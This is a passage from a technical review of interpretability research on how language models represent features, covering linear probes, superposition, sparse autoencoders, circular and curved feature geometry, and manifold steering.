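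Whether a feature appears to be stored as a direction can also depend on how researchers define it. OthelloGPT is a small transformer trained on the moves of Othello, a board game with black and white stones. Linear probes for "black or white" were right only 62% to 75% of the time, which suggested a nonlinear representation. Linear probes for "my stone or your stone" later reached 99% accuracy in a middle layer.

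A single counterexample refutes the strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are linear. The weak form, that some features are linear, is almost impossible to refute because anyone can reply that a nonlinear feature wasn't one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore propose testing one feature at a time, in a stated model, layer and dataset, and reporting separately whether a probe can decode the feature and whether the model uses it.

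### A formal version for the last layer

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) made the claims precise for the step where the model predicts the next word. If λ is the model's final vector for a text and γ(y) is the unembedding matrix's vector for word y, the probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)).

A concept here is a property of the next word that can change by itself, such as male to female. It has a direction u if γ("queen") − γ("king"), γ("woman") − γ("man") and all similar differences point along u. The link to probing takes one line:

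ln(P("queen")/P("king")) = λ·(γ("queen") − γ("king")) = α (λ·u), with α > 0

So u is a linear probe for whether the model predicts the female word. To steer the model, the analyst adds a second vector v to λ. This vector must satisfy v·u > 0, so that "queen" becomes more probable relative to "king". It must also satisfy v·u′ = 0 for every concept u′ that can vary independently of gender, so that the probability of "king" relative to the French "roi" doesn't change. In general, u and v are different vectors.

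If we multiply every word vector γ by an invertible matrix A and every context vector λ by the transpose of A⁻¹, all the products λ·γ stay the same, and so do the predictions, but the cosine similarities between word vectors can change. For example, the word differences (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. Multiplying the first coordinate of every word vector by 3 turns them into (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8, and dividing the first coordinate of every λ by 3 keeps the predictions unchanged. Since the training loss depends only on the predictions, it can't determine which cosine is right.

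Park and colleagues instead choose an inner product in which concepts that vary independently are at right angles. They assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, such concepts are independent. Knowing that a word is French, for example, says little about whether it refers to a man. This leads them to

⟨u, u′⟩ = uᵀ C⁻¹ u′

where C is the covariance matrix of the word vectors over the vocabulary. With this choice, v = C⁻¹u, so pairs of words are enough to construct a steering vector. The assumption doesn't fix the inner product completely. It leaves d free numbers, which they set to one for want of a principle.

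"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested LLaMA-2 7B on 27 concepts, including verb forms, country and capital, and translation between languages. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the differences between the vectors of paired words lined up with the concept's direction much better than differences between random words did. The French–Spanish direction, computed from word pairs alone, also separated French from Spanish passages of Wikipedia, while the male–female direction did not. For the prompt "Long live the", adding enough of the male–female steering vector made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five.

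Most pairs of concepts were nearly at right angles under the new inner product, but this is much weaker evidence, because random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that the reported orthogonality appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. Lee and colleagues note that multiplying by C⁻¹ can itself make random vectors nearly orthogonal. These objections don't apply to the comparison with random word pairs or the steering results, which don't depend on orthogonality.

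### Inside the model

The problem with cosines is milder in the residual stream of a pre-norm model, because RMSNorm rules out every change of axes except rotations and reflections, which preserve cosines. The cosine between two residual vectors is therefore a definite property of the model, though it need not measure similarity in meaning. This isn't true of the queries and keys in an attention head. Yao and colleagues point out that one can transform the query matrix almost freely and compensate in the key matrix, which can change the cosines between keys without changing the model's behaviour.

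The theorems of Park and colleagues apply only to the last layer, but most probing and steering takes place in intermediate layers. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal", but still only for the last layer. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) offers an explanation of linear structure based on softmax and the training loss, also only for the last layer. Yet experiments tend to find the clearest linear features in earlier layers. In one study of refusal, truthfulness and other behaviours, probes and steering worked best at layer 15 of 28. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

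Training data may help explain which relations become linear. Merullo and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the vector for an object, such as a capital city, from a linear function of the vector for its subject, the country. This worked for relations whose subjects and objects often occur together in the training data, but not for rarer ones, such as the relation between a company and its chief executive. The finding is a correlation, and frequent pairs may also differ from rare ones in other ways.

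### Superposition and interference

The superposition hypothesis says that models store many more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly orthogonal. If the directions had to be exactly orthogonal, a residual vector in Llama 3.1 8B could hold at most 4,096 features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks that had to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. The networks learned to store more features than they had dimensions when each feature was rarely active. According to *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026), independent features ended up almost orthogonal in these networks, while correlated features interfered positively, so that the presence of one raised the reading of the other.

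The price of superposition is interference. If all directions have length 1, reading feature i along its own direction gives

aᵢ·h = zᵢ + Σ zⱼ (aᵢ·aⱼ), summed over the other active features j

Suppose d = 4,096, the directions are random and 50 other features are active with strength 1. Each product aᵢ·aⱼ has mean zero and standard deviation 1/64, so the noise in the reading has a standard deviation of √50/64, or about 0.11. An active feature then reads about 1 ± 0.11 and an inactive one 0 ± 0.11. A threshold of 0.5 is 4.5 standard deviations from either. The number of active features determines how long this remains true:

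| Other active features | Standard deviation of the noise | Inactive features that read above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.0003% |
| 400 | 0.31 | 5.5% |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 31% |

With 50 of a million features active, about three inactive features would wrongly appear active, compared with about 55,000 if 400 were active. The total number of features doesn't affect the noise in a single reading, so a model can store a vast number of features as long as each token activates only a few. A block can also suppress the remaining noise with a nonlinear function that sets small readings to zero.

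This calculation describes typical combinations of features. Garg and colleagues require linear probes to read every feature accurately for every combination of k active features out of m. They prove that a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough, and that nearly that many are necessary. The square comes from the worst case, in which the interference terms all have the same sign. For 50 features, each with a cosine of 1/64, the interference then adds up to 0.78 instead of the typical 0.11. If the decoder can be nonlinear, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. Ignoring constants, which depend on the tolerated error, the two formulas give about 34,500 and 500 dimensions for 50 active features out of a million. For a fixed k, the number of features that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in both cases, and in the linear case doubling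 the dimensions squares it.

These results show that superposition is possible, but not that language models use it. The usual evidence that they do is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, as they would if features outnumbered dimensions. However, Barez and colleagues cite Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who found such neurons even when there were enough for every feature to have its own. Barez and colleagues also caution that the methods used to find features in superposition can return interpretable features even when there is no superposition.

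### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the directions aᵢ and strengths zᵢ from activations alone. It has two parts. The encoder computes a list of strengths, and the decoder adds up the corresponding directions:

z = ReLU(W_in h + b_in)

ĥ = W_out z + b_out

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The columns of W_out are the dictionary, with one direction per feature. In the middle layers of a model, the dictionary typically has 4 to 8 times as many entries as the activation has coordinates, which would be 16,384 to 32,768 for Llama 3.1 8B, though some dictionaries have millions. Older sparse coding methods search for the best strengths separately for each vector, which is too slow at this scale, so the encoder learns to predict the strengths in one step. The encoder's rows act as probes and the decoder's columns as feature directions, so a feature's probe can differ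 from its direction, as in the "cat" example.

Training minimises the average over many activations of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

Here λ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. The penalty uses the sum of the strengths rather than the number of active features, because that number changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient. The columns of W_out usually have length 1, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns, without reducing the number of active features.

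The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate feature strengths. If a single feature with true strength s is active and the SAE estimates its strength as z, the loss is (s − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = s − λ/2. With s = 1 and λ = 0.4, the estimate is 0.8. TopK SAEs avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest encoder outputs for each token, commonly 32 to 150, with the rest set to zero. Batch TopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so complicated tokens can have more active features than simple ones. JumpReLU SAEs instead learn a separate threshold for each feature.

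All these versions treat each token's vector as a separate sample, although vectors from the same text are not independent. Unlike a density model, an SAE also doesn't estimate how probable an activation is.

### Uneven lengths and extreme tokens

Squared error gives long vectors far more weight than short ones. In the earlier example based on LLaMA2-7B, a first token with values of 2,557 and −1,507 has a squared length of about 8.8 million. A vector whose 4,096 entries are all 0.2 has a squared length of 164. If the SAE gets the first token's length wrong by 10%, the squared error is about 88,000, more than the total error from reconstructing 500 of the smaller vectors as zero. Without some preprocessing, much of training would go toward reconstructing a vector that is almost the same in every text.

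Gemma Scope (Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, divided all activations from one place in the model by a constant to make their mean squared length 1. This lets the same training settings work at layers with very different norms, but first tokens remain just as extreme relative to the rest. Gao and colleagues, who introduced TopK SAEs for language models, subtracted from each vector the average of its own coordinates and then rescaled it to length 1, so every token counts about equally. Rescaling loses little of what the next block reads, but the reconstruction must be scaled back to the original length before it can replace the activation in the stream. Another option is to leave out first tokens, but then the dictionary can't represent them.

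The learned offset b_out accounts for the component that all vectors share, so the dictionary doesn't need an entry for the mean. The loss still penalizes errors of equal length equally in every direction, but a small error in a direction that later blocks are sensitive to can do more damage than a large one elsewhere.

### How well do dictionaries describe activations?

The most direct test is to measure how much of an activation a sparse autoencoder (SAE) fails to reconstruct. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs Smith and Tegmark, 2025) found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of this error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its length. Larger SAEs also had large errors in mostly the same contexts as smaller ones. Random noise should not produce these patterns, so the SAEs leave out something systematic.

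Replacing activations with their reconstructions tests whether the missing part matters to the model. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment that used cross-layer transcoders, relatives of SAEs that reconstruct the outputs of feed-forward blocks, on an 18-layer transformer. When the reconstructions replaced all of these outputs, the model's top prediction matched the original on only about half the prompts. Errors accumulate over 18 layers, so a single SAE would disrupt the model less. On SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs, more accurate reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably improve performance on practical tasks.

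The features an SAE finds depend on the size of its dictionary. In feature splitting, one feature of a small SAE becomes several in a larger one. A feature that responds to "bank" in every sense may split into one for investment banks and one for river banks, which is an improvement. But larger dictionaries can also produce features that only detect particular words. There is no obvious dictionary size at which the features match the ones the model uses.

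Feature absorption is more harmful because it makes a feature unreliable. An SAE's feature for words that start with S may fail on "short" because a separate feature for "short" includes part of the same direction. The training loss encourages this. If the activation for "short" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for the initial S and one for the word, two separate entries reconstruct it with strengths of 1 and 1, which add 2 to the sparsity penalty. A single entry halfway between them reconstructs it equally well with a strength of √2, which adds about 1.41. In a TopK SAE, the merged entry frees a place for another active feature. A linear probe for the first letter would still detect the S in "short".

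SAEs also vary with the random seed, and two training runs with the same data and design often share fewer than half of their features. Frequent, clear features tend to recur, while rare ones vary widely. A claim that a model "has" some rare feature may therefore hold for one SAE but not another. In poorly tuned SAEs, 10% to 50% of dictionary entries hardly ever activate.

There may be true features to find despite this instability. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves that they are identifiable if activations are exact sums of at most K features and every combination of features occurs. Any other dictionary that uses its entries efficiently then needs at least 2K features for some input, so the true one can be recognized by its sparsity. But language violates the second condition. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, so the feature for "short" never occurs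 without the feature for an initial S. Absorption is the sort of error one would expect in such cases, and more training data would not fix it.

### What SAEs are still good for

An SAE can be useful even if its dictionary is imperfect. Many SAE features are easier to interpret than single neurons, and some change the model's behaviour when researchers manipulate them. In Claude 3 Sonnet, released by Anthropic in 2024, strengthening a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model write about the bridge. Groups of related features also tend to be more stable across training seeds than individual features, so the broad content of a dictionary is more trustworthy than any one feature.

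Some researchers fine-tune a language model together with an SAE while forcing the SAE's dictionary directions to be nearly orthogonal, which makes the modified model's features uniquely recoverable. But this can't establish that the original model had the same features.

Barez and colleagues conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is a useful approximation that holds in some settings. They also conclude that an SAE gives one valid approximate decomposition of the activations, and that others may be as good. They consider SAEs best suited to cases where researchers don't yet know which features to look for, and supervised methods such as linear probes more direct when the concept is chosen in advance. They recommend treating an SAE feature as meaningful only after checking that removing it makes the concept disappear from the output, that activating it alone makes the concept appear,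 and that nothing else changes.

Any dictionary whose entries each stand for a separate concept would fail on a few of the known counterexamples. For example, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, which needs at least two dimensions.

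## When does a concept form a curve or a surface?

The circle of weekdays is one of several known cases in which a concept takes up more than one direction. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) offers a definition of shape that covers all of them. Keep everything else about the input fixed at c, change only the concept's value v, and take the average activation at each value:

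φ(v) = average of h over inputs where the concept has value v and everything else equals c

The concept's shape is the path that φ(v) follows as v changes. The paper applies this to MolmoBot, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. The open and closed states of the gripper give two points. The angle of the wrist gives an open arc instead of a circle, because the joints can't turn all the way round. The distance from the gripper to its target is a single number, but its path is L-shaped. One direction tracks distances above 15 cm, and another, almost at right angles, tracks the last 15 cm.

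A linear probe can't reveal whether a concept forms a curve or a surface. Suppose a concept with values t from 0 to 1 produces the activations (t, 0) in one model and (t, t²) in another. A probe that reads the first coordinate recovers t perfectly in both, although the activations form a straight line in the first model and a curve in the second.

Researchers can rarely change one thing in a text and leave the rest the same, as they can when they move an object in a robot simulator. Most studies therefore average activations over many passages and rely on the other differences to cancel. The resulting curve passes through these averages, and individual activations can lie far from it. For example, if the curve is a circle of radius 1 and each passage adds its own component of length 3 at right angles to the circle's plane, every activation is at least 3 from the curve.

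### Seven days on a circle

If the seven days of the week lie on a line, two of them must be at the ends. With Monday at 1 and Sunday at 7, these neighbours are farther apart than any other pair. Also, no linear map x → ax + b can move every day to the next. Applying it seven times would have to return each day to where it started, which requires a⁷ = 1, so a = 1, and then 7b = 0, so b = 0. That map leaves every day in place. A nonlinear function could move Monday through Saturday up by one and send Sunday back to Monday, but it would need a separate rule for Sunday.

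In two dimensions, day k can have the coordinates

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

"One day later" is then a rotation by 360/7, or about 51 degrees. Each day is a distance of 0.87 from its two neighbours and 1.95 from the two days opposite it.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, gave the first formal definition of features that need several dimensions. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. They give the latitude and longitude of a place as an example of independent parts, and the breed of a dog as an example of parts that never occur together. A circle meets neither condition, because its two coordinates depend on each other (if the first is 1, the second must be 0) and both are active at most points. Real activations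 meet such conditions only roughly, so Engels and colleagues measure how reducible a feature is.

Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features with SAEs. Two dictionary entries could span the plane of a circle, but most points on the circle would then need both. The sparsity penalty therefore favours more entries, each covering a small part of the circle. Neighbouring entries have similar directions, so they grouped entries by cosine similarity and reconstructed activations from one group at a time. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days of the week, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th for irreducibility, and all three showed circular order. The leading principal component of these groups usually measured how strongly the feature was active, which set the radius of the circle, so the shape resembles a cone.

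Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, while Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions correctly, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

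In the two larger models, the researchers replaced the point on the circle with that of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. In Mistral, they also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the angle.

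The points for the seven days of the week form a curve only if intermediate values can lie between them. Phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" provide such values. In layer 30 of Mistral, the early version of each day lay closer to the day before and the late version closer to the day after, so the space between the points is meaningful.

### Counting characters in a line

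Line-break prediction, which models learn from ordinary text, is a more detailed example. Many documents have a fixed line width, and to predict where a line breaks, a model has to track how many characters the line already contains. It receives only token numbers, which don't show how long a token is. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published in October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these breaks. They took prose, removed its line breaks and wrapped it again at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks with high probability.

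Gurnee and colleagues tracked the number of characters since the last line break, including those of the current token. When they averaged the layer-2 residual vectors for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve. A linear probe after layer 1 predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, but such accuracy does not show that the count is represented along a single direction. Six principal components captured 95% of the curve's variance. Removing this six-dimensional subspace greatly worsened predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average for one count with the average for another, within the same subspace, changed whether the model broke the line.

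Normalisation helps explain why a curve separates neighbouring counts better than a line. It makes each block's input depend only on the direction of the residual vector, and the directions of points on a straight line span at most 180 degrees. Over 149 steps, neighbouring counts therefore differ by at most 1.2 degrees on average. These angles are also uneven. If the line passes 10 units from the origin and counts are 1 unit apart, neighbours differ by 5.7 degrees nearest the origin but only 0.1 degrees at the ends.

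A curve that winds through more dimensions can be longer without its vectors becoming longer. Take, for example,

x(t) = (cos t, sin t, cos 3t, sin 3t, cos 5t, sin 5t)/√3

with t running from 0 to 180 degrees as the count goes from 1 to 150. Every vector has length 1, and neighbouring counts differ by about 4.1 degrees, more than three times the average for a line.

The drawback of the extra resolution is that points far apart on this curve can be more similar than points closer together. The cosine between two points falls to zero when their counts are about 25 apart, then to −0.24 at 37, and rises back to 0.17 at 62. Gurnee and colleagues found the same alternation in Haiku and call it ringing. They show that it arises whenever many vectors that should resemble only their neighbours have to fit into a few dimensions. In one simulation, 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions attracted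 their nearest neighbours and repelled all others, and settled into a rippled curve.

Gurnee and colleagues also found ten dictionary features that each cover part of the curve. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters, and another from 45 to 65. Usually two or three were active at once, and together the ten reproduced the average curve closely, with slight kinks. The ranges were wider at higher counts, so the model distinguishes 20 from 25 characters more sharply than 120 from 125.

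### How attention heads compare two counts

The model must also compare the current count i with the line width k, which it stores at earlier line breaks. If it represented each number along a single direction, the inner product of an attention head's query and key would be proportional to i × k, which grows with both numbers and has no peak where they are close.

On a circle, the head can compare them by rotation. Suppose the head's weights place the key for width k at the angle ωk and the query for count i at ω(i + e), where e is a fixed offset. Their inner product is

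cos(ω(k − i − e))

This is largest when exactly e characters remain, whatever the line width. The head then attends most strongly to the earlier line break, which signals that the end of the line is near.

Haiku's heads do something similar with the rippled curves. In the residual stream, the probe directions for count and width had a cosine of at most about 0.25, and they matched best when the count equaled the width. The query and key matrices of one such head raised the maximum cosine to nearly 1 and shifted the best match to a width slightly above the count. Another head in the same layer showed almost no such structure.

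The output of a single head is ambiguous, because a cosine has equal values on both sides of its peak. In Haiku, one head gave similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining. The model therefore uses several heads with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes all relevant distances.

The last step needs much less curvature. Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the expected next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Whether the word fits depends on the difference between the two numbers, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. Gurnee and colleagues derived such a boundary from averages and tested it on real text. In 91% of random pairs of one position with a line break and one without, the position with the break scored higher.

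### The same count in Gemma

This curve may differ between models. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) repeated part of the analysis on Gemma 3 4B, using *Pride and Prejudice* wrapped at 30 to 80 characters. In early layers, the averages formed nearly a line, with the higher counts squeezed together. A smooth spiral appeared only at layers 18 and 22 of 34, whereas Haiku had its curve by layer 2.

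Yet the count subspace affected Gemma's predictions most in layers 0 to 5, before the spiral was visible. Gemma may therefore do part of the task with a simpler code. The evidence is also less direct than for Haiku. The paper's text calls the averaged vectors residual vectors, but the plot's caption calls them activations of hidden units in the feed-forward blocks. The text and caption also differ on whether the spiral gains detail or fades by layer 26.

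In Gemma, seven of the eight clearest character-count features at layer 20 had a matching hidden unit that was most active at about the same position in the line. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the curve in Haiku to attention heads, each of which contributes a nearly straight piece in the first layer. Feed-forward blocks may play a larger part in shaping the curve in Gemma than in Haiku.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

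In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) predicted a shape in advance, whereas in the examples above researchers found a shape and then explained it. They trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov processes, which have a few hidden states. At each step, the process emits a token and moves to a state with fixed probabilities. An observer sees only the tokens and has to infer the state.

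The observer's belief is a list of probabilities η, one per state. For each token x, a matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probabilities of emitting x while moving from one state to another. After seeing x, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

where 1 is a column of ones, so that the division makes the probabilities sum to one.

One process in the paper repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. It has three states, depending on whether the fixed 0, the fixed 1 or the random bit comes next. An observer who joins at an unknown point assigns probability 1/3 to each. The first token they see is the fixed 1 with probability 1/3, and a random bit that happens to be 1 with probability 1/6. So after seeing a 1, the observer believes with probability 2/3 that a random bit comes next and with probability 1/3 that the fixed 0 does. If the next token is also 1, it must be the random bit, so the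 observer knows that a 0 comes next.

With three states, every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty, and each token moves the point. In a process called Mess3, which has three states and three tokens, the reachable beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with d = 64 on its output. They then looked for a linear map from the final residual vectors h to the correct beliefs b:

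b ≈ Wh + c

The map recovered a two-dimensional picture that closely matched the predicted fractal. A regression on 64 inputs can fit many things by chance, but a map fitted on 20% of the data gave similar results on the remaining 80%. When the beliefs were assigned to the wrong sequences, the picture collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The fractal emerged gradually during training.

A second process, RRXOR, was used to test whether the vectors contain more than the next-token prediction. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. An observer can hold 36 different beliefs about the process's state, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token but different ones for later tokens. Distances between the recovered beliefs followed distances between the true beliefs (R² of 0.95) much more closely than they followed distances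 between next-token predictions (R² of 0.31). Shai and colleagues had to combine the residual vectors of all layers to find this structure. It was missing from the final layer, where only the next-token prediction is needed.

Engels and colleagues describe this analysis as restricted to a toy setting. The regression requires the correct belief for every sequence, which nobody can compute for ordinary text because its hidden process is unknown. Researchers can partly address this by giving a pretrained model text from a simple artificial process. When Llama 3.1 8B reads a long random walk on a grid whose squares have arbitrary names such as "film" and "rain", its activations come to reflect the layout of the grid. However, each word reveals the current square, so the model has no uncertainty about where the walk is, and Bayesian updating about the walk's position remains untested.

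### Steering along a curve

If a model uses a curve, moving an activation along it should change the output more naturally than moving it in a straight line. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?". They worked with the last token's residual vector at layer 28 of 32, as follows:

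1. Reduce the activations for all prompts in a task to 64 principal components.
2. Average the activations that share a correct answer, which gives seven points for weekdays.
3. Fit a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces, that passes exactly through these points. For weekdays and months, the curve closes on itself.
4. Move from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line, and let the model continue from each step.

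Along the curve, the probability moved through the days in order. On the straight path, it often jumped between days that are not neighbours, and words unrelated to the task sometimes became more likely than any single day. This may be because a straight path can pass near the centre of the circle, where all seven days are about equally close. On a circle of radius 1, for example, Tuesday and Friday are 154 degrees apart, so the midpoint of the line between them is only 0.22 from the centre.

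To measure how natural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve through the model's usual output probabilities. At each step, they computed the distance from the steered output p to the nearest output q on that curve, which is zero if the two are identical:

D(p, q) = −ln(√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + …)

The table gives the total over the 50 steps, averaged over pairs of answers.

| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
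|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The straight path deviated 2.6 to 3 times as much, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Steering along the curve changed only the 64 principal components of each prompt's activation, while straight-line steering replaced the entire activation with a mixture of two averages. Some of the unnatural output may come from losing the prompt's information outside those components. A fairer test would follow the straight line within the same 64 dimensions.

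Wurgaft and colleagues partly answered this objection by running the experiment in reverse. They chose the outputs they wanted, a smooth passage from one answer to another, and searched for activations that would produce them. The search started from a straight line and could change only 32 of the 64 components, but it ended much closer to the fitted curve. For weekdays, months and letters, the curve accounted for 75% to 78% of the variation in the resulting paths, compared with 23% to 42% for a straight line. For ages, the curve accounted for 47% and the line for 24%.

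The method also works on surfaces. In the grid task, the average activations for the 25 squares of a 5 × 5 grid formed a dome-shaped sheet. Moving along one of the sheet's two coordinates changed the predicted row but barely affected the predicted column. Weekdays also formed a surface in Llama 3.1 70B. The model was less certain when questions added more days, and the circles for different ranges of added days stacked into a curved cylinder. Position around the cylinder corresponded to the day, and position along it correlated with the model's uncertainty.

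These tasks suit the method well because the possible answers are the values of the concept itself, and their order is known in advance, which makes it possible to fit the curve. Layer 28 is also close to the output, so a match between the shapes of activations and outputs is less surprising there than in the middle of the model.

### Why curves arise

Wurgaft and colleagues trace the weekday circle to the statistics of the training data, citing work by Modell, Karkada, Prieto and their colleagues. The argument rests on symmetry. Suppose the similarity between two weekdays depends only on how many days apart they are, say 1 for the same day, 0.5 for neighbours, 0.2 at two days and 0.1 at three. The principal components of any seven vectors with these similarities are waves around the week. The slowest wave comes as a pair, a cosine and a sine, and plotting one against the other gives a circle.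 The circle therefore follows from the similarities between days, without a separate representation of the fact that weeks repeat. With these numbers, it holds 62% of the variance, and faster waves account for the rest.

Similar reasoning applies to quantities without a cycle, except that the curve stays open. According to Gurnee and colleagues, Modell and colleagues (2025) found rippled curves for colours, dates and years that all resemble the seam of a baseball when drawn in three dimensions.

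Training statistics can't explain every case directly. In the grid task, the model never saw the words' layout in training, so it must build the sheet from the prompt. How useful a shape is may also matter. Haiku stores character counts up to 150 in a strongly curved form, but the number of characters remaining has a smaller range and needs fewer dimensions.

### Do curves contradict the linear hypothesis?

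Circles contradict only one part of the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that every feature lies along a single direction. Engels and colleagues propose to keep the other part, that features add up, in the form

h ≈ V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

where each fᵢ is now a short list of numbers, two for a weekday, and the matrix Vᵢ places it in its own low-dimensional subspace. Different subspaces are nearly at right angles. They regard such features as linear because each stays within a flat subspace. The fractal of beliefs shows how little this restricts the shape, since a linear map can read the beliefs even though the points form an intricate pattern.

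The additive claim has had less direct testing. When Engels and colleagues moved a weekday around its circle, they replaced the rest of the activation with an average, so the result doesn't show that the circle combines freely with other features. Gurnee and colleagues left the rest of the activation unchanged and added the difference between two averages, which is a better test, but they report it for only one prompt. Adding the same vector would fail in some languages if, for instance, the weekday circle lay in a different plane in each language.

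SAE features can describe a curve accurately, as the ten character-count features do, but a curve has no natural number of pieces. A larger dictionary could divide the same curve into 20 pieces just as well, which may explain some feature splitting. For a known quantity such as a count, the curve is a simpler description than a list of features.

It is unclear how many concepts form curves or surfaces. Engels and colleagues found few interpretable examples beyond dates and could not tell whether others were rare or their method had missed them. Most known cases are quantities with an obvious order, such as days, ages, positions and counts. Wurgaft and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested their approach on abstract concepts such as refusal or flattery, whose values have no agreed order for fitting a curve.

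## How does the preceding text change a token's activation?

To find the curve for a concept, researchers average activations over many passages, which removes most of what each passage's own wording contributes. For a single token, that contribution can be large, because the first attention block adds to the token's fixed embedding e a mixture of the vectors up to that point:

h = e + Σ wⱼ O V xⱼ, summed over the heads and over all tokens j up to the current one

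In an attention head, xⱼ is the normalised vector of token j, wⱼ is the attention weight on it, and V and O are the head's value and output matrices. The same word has different vectors in two texts because the xⱼ differ and the weights depend on them. Later attention blocks mix vectors that already contain context, so information can reach a word through several intermediate tokens.

Only earlier text can change a token's activation. In "The old man the boat", "man" is the verb, but readers usually take it for a noun until they reach "the boat". The token "man" has exactly the same residual vectors in this sentence as in "The old man slept". If a model recovers the right reading, it can do so only in the vectors of later tokens.

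### How activations change along a text

A sequence's values may be correlated with earlier values, and its statistics may change with position, which makes it non-stationary. These two kinds of dependence on the past are easy to confuse, but neither implies the other. For example, if each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh noise of constant size, successive values are strongly correlated, but once the sequence has settled, position 500 has the same statistics as position 50.

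Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, looked for both in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using text from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books, code and other documents. To see whether the number of dimensions changes, they took the vectors at one position in many texts, scaled each to length 1 and computed

effective dimension = 1 / (average of (x·y)² over pairs of vectors from different texts)

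If the vectors are spread equally over k perpendicular directions, two of them share a direction with probability 1/k, so the average is 1/k and the effective dimension is k. This effective dimension is the participation ratio of the scaled vectors, computed without subtracting their mean. The paper calls it intrinsic dimension, though the calculation doesn't use distances between neighbours.

The effective dimension rose steadily with position in both models. Lubana and colleagues conclude that activations accumulate information along a text, so later tokens take more concepts to describe. This is plausible, but the vectors were not centred, so some of the growth could come from a shrinking common component. The average of a squared cosine is at least the square of the average cosine, so vectors with an average cosine of 0.2 have an effective dimension of at most 25. If the average cosine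 fell to 0.1 later in the text, the limit would rise to 100. Repeating the measurement on centred vectors would separate the two explanations.

For comparison, Lubana and colleagues built a stationary surrogate by shuffling the vectors among positions within each text. A vector from position 400 may then appear at position 10, so every position contains the same mixture of early and late vectors. The surrogate's effective dimension stayed nearly constant, as expected, so the rise in the real data is unlikely to be sampling noise.

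They also measured autocorrelation, here the cosine similarity between a token's vector and those of tokens 5 to 20 places earlier. In a stationary sequence, this similarity would depend only on the distance between the two tokens. In both models, it also depended on the tokens' position in the text. The surrogate for this test replaces each similarity with the average over all pairs the same distance apart, so it can't vary with position and only shows what a stationary pattern would look like.

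### How much of a vector lies in the span of its context?

Lubana and colleagues found that the previous 500 tokens explain up to 80% of the variance of a token's vector. They centred the vectors, projected each target vector onto the subspace spanned by the vectors before it, and divided the variance of the projections by the variance of the targets.

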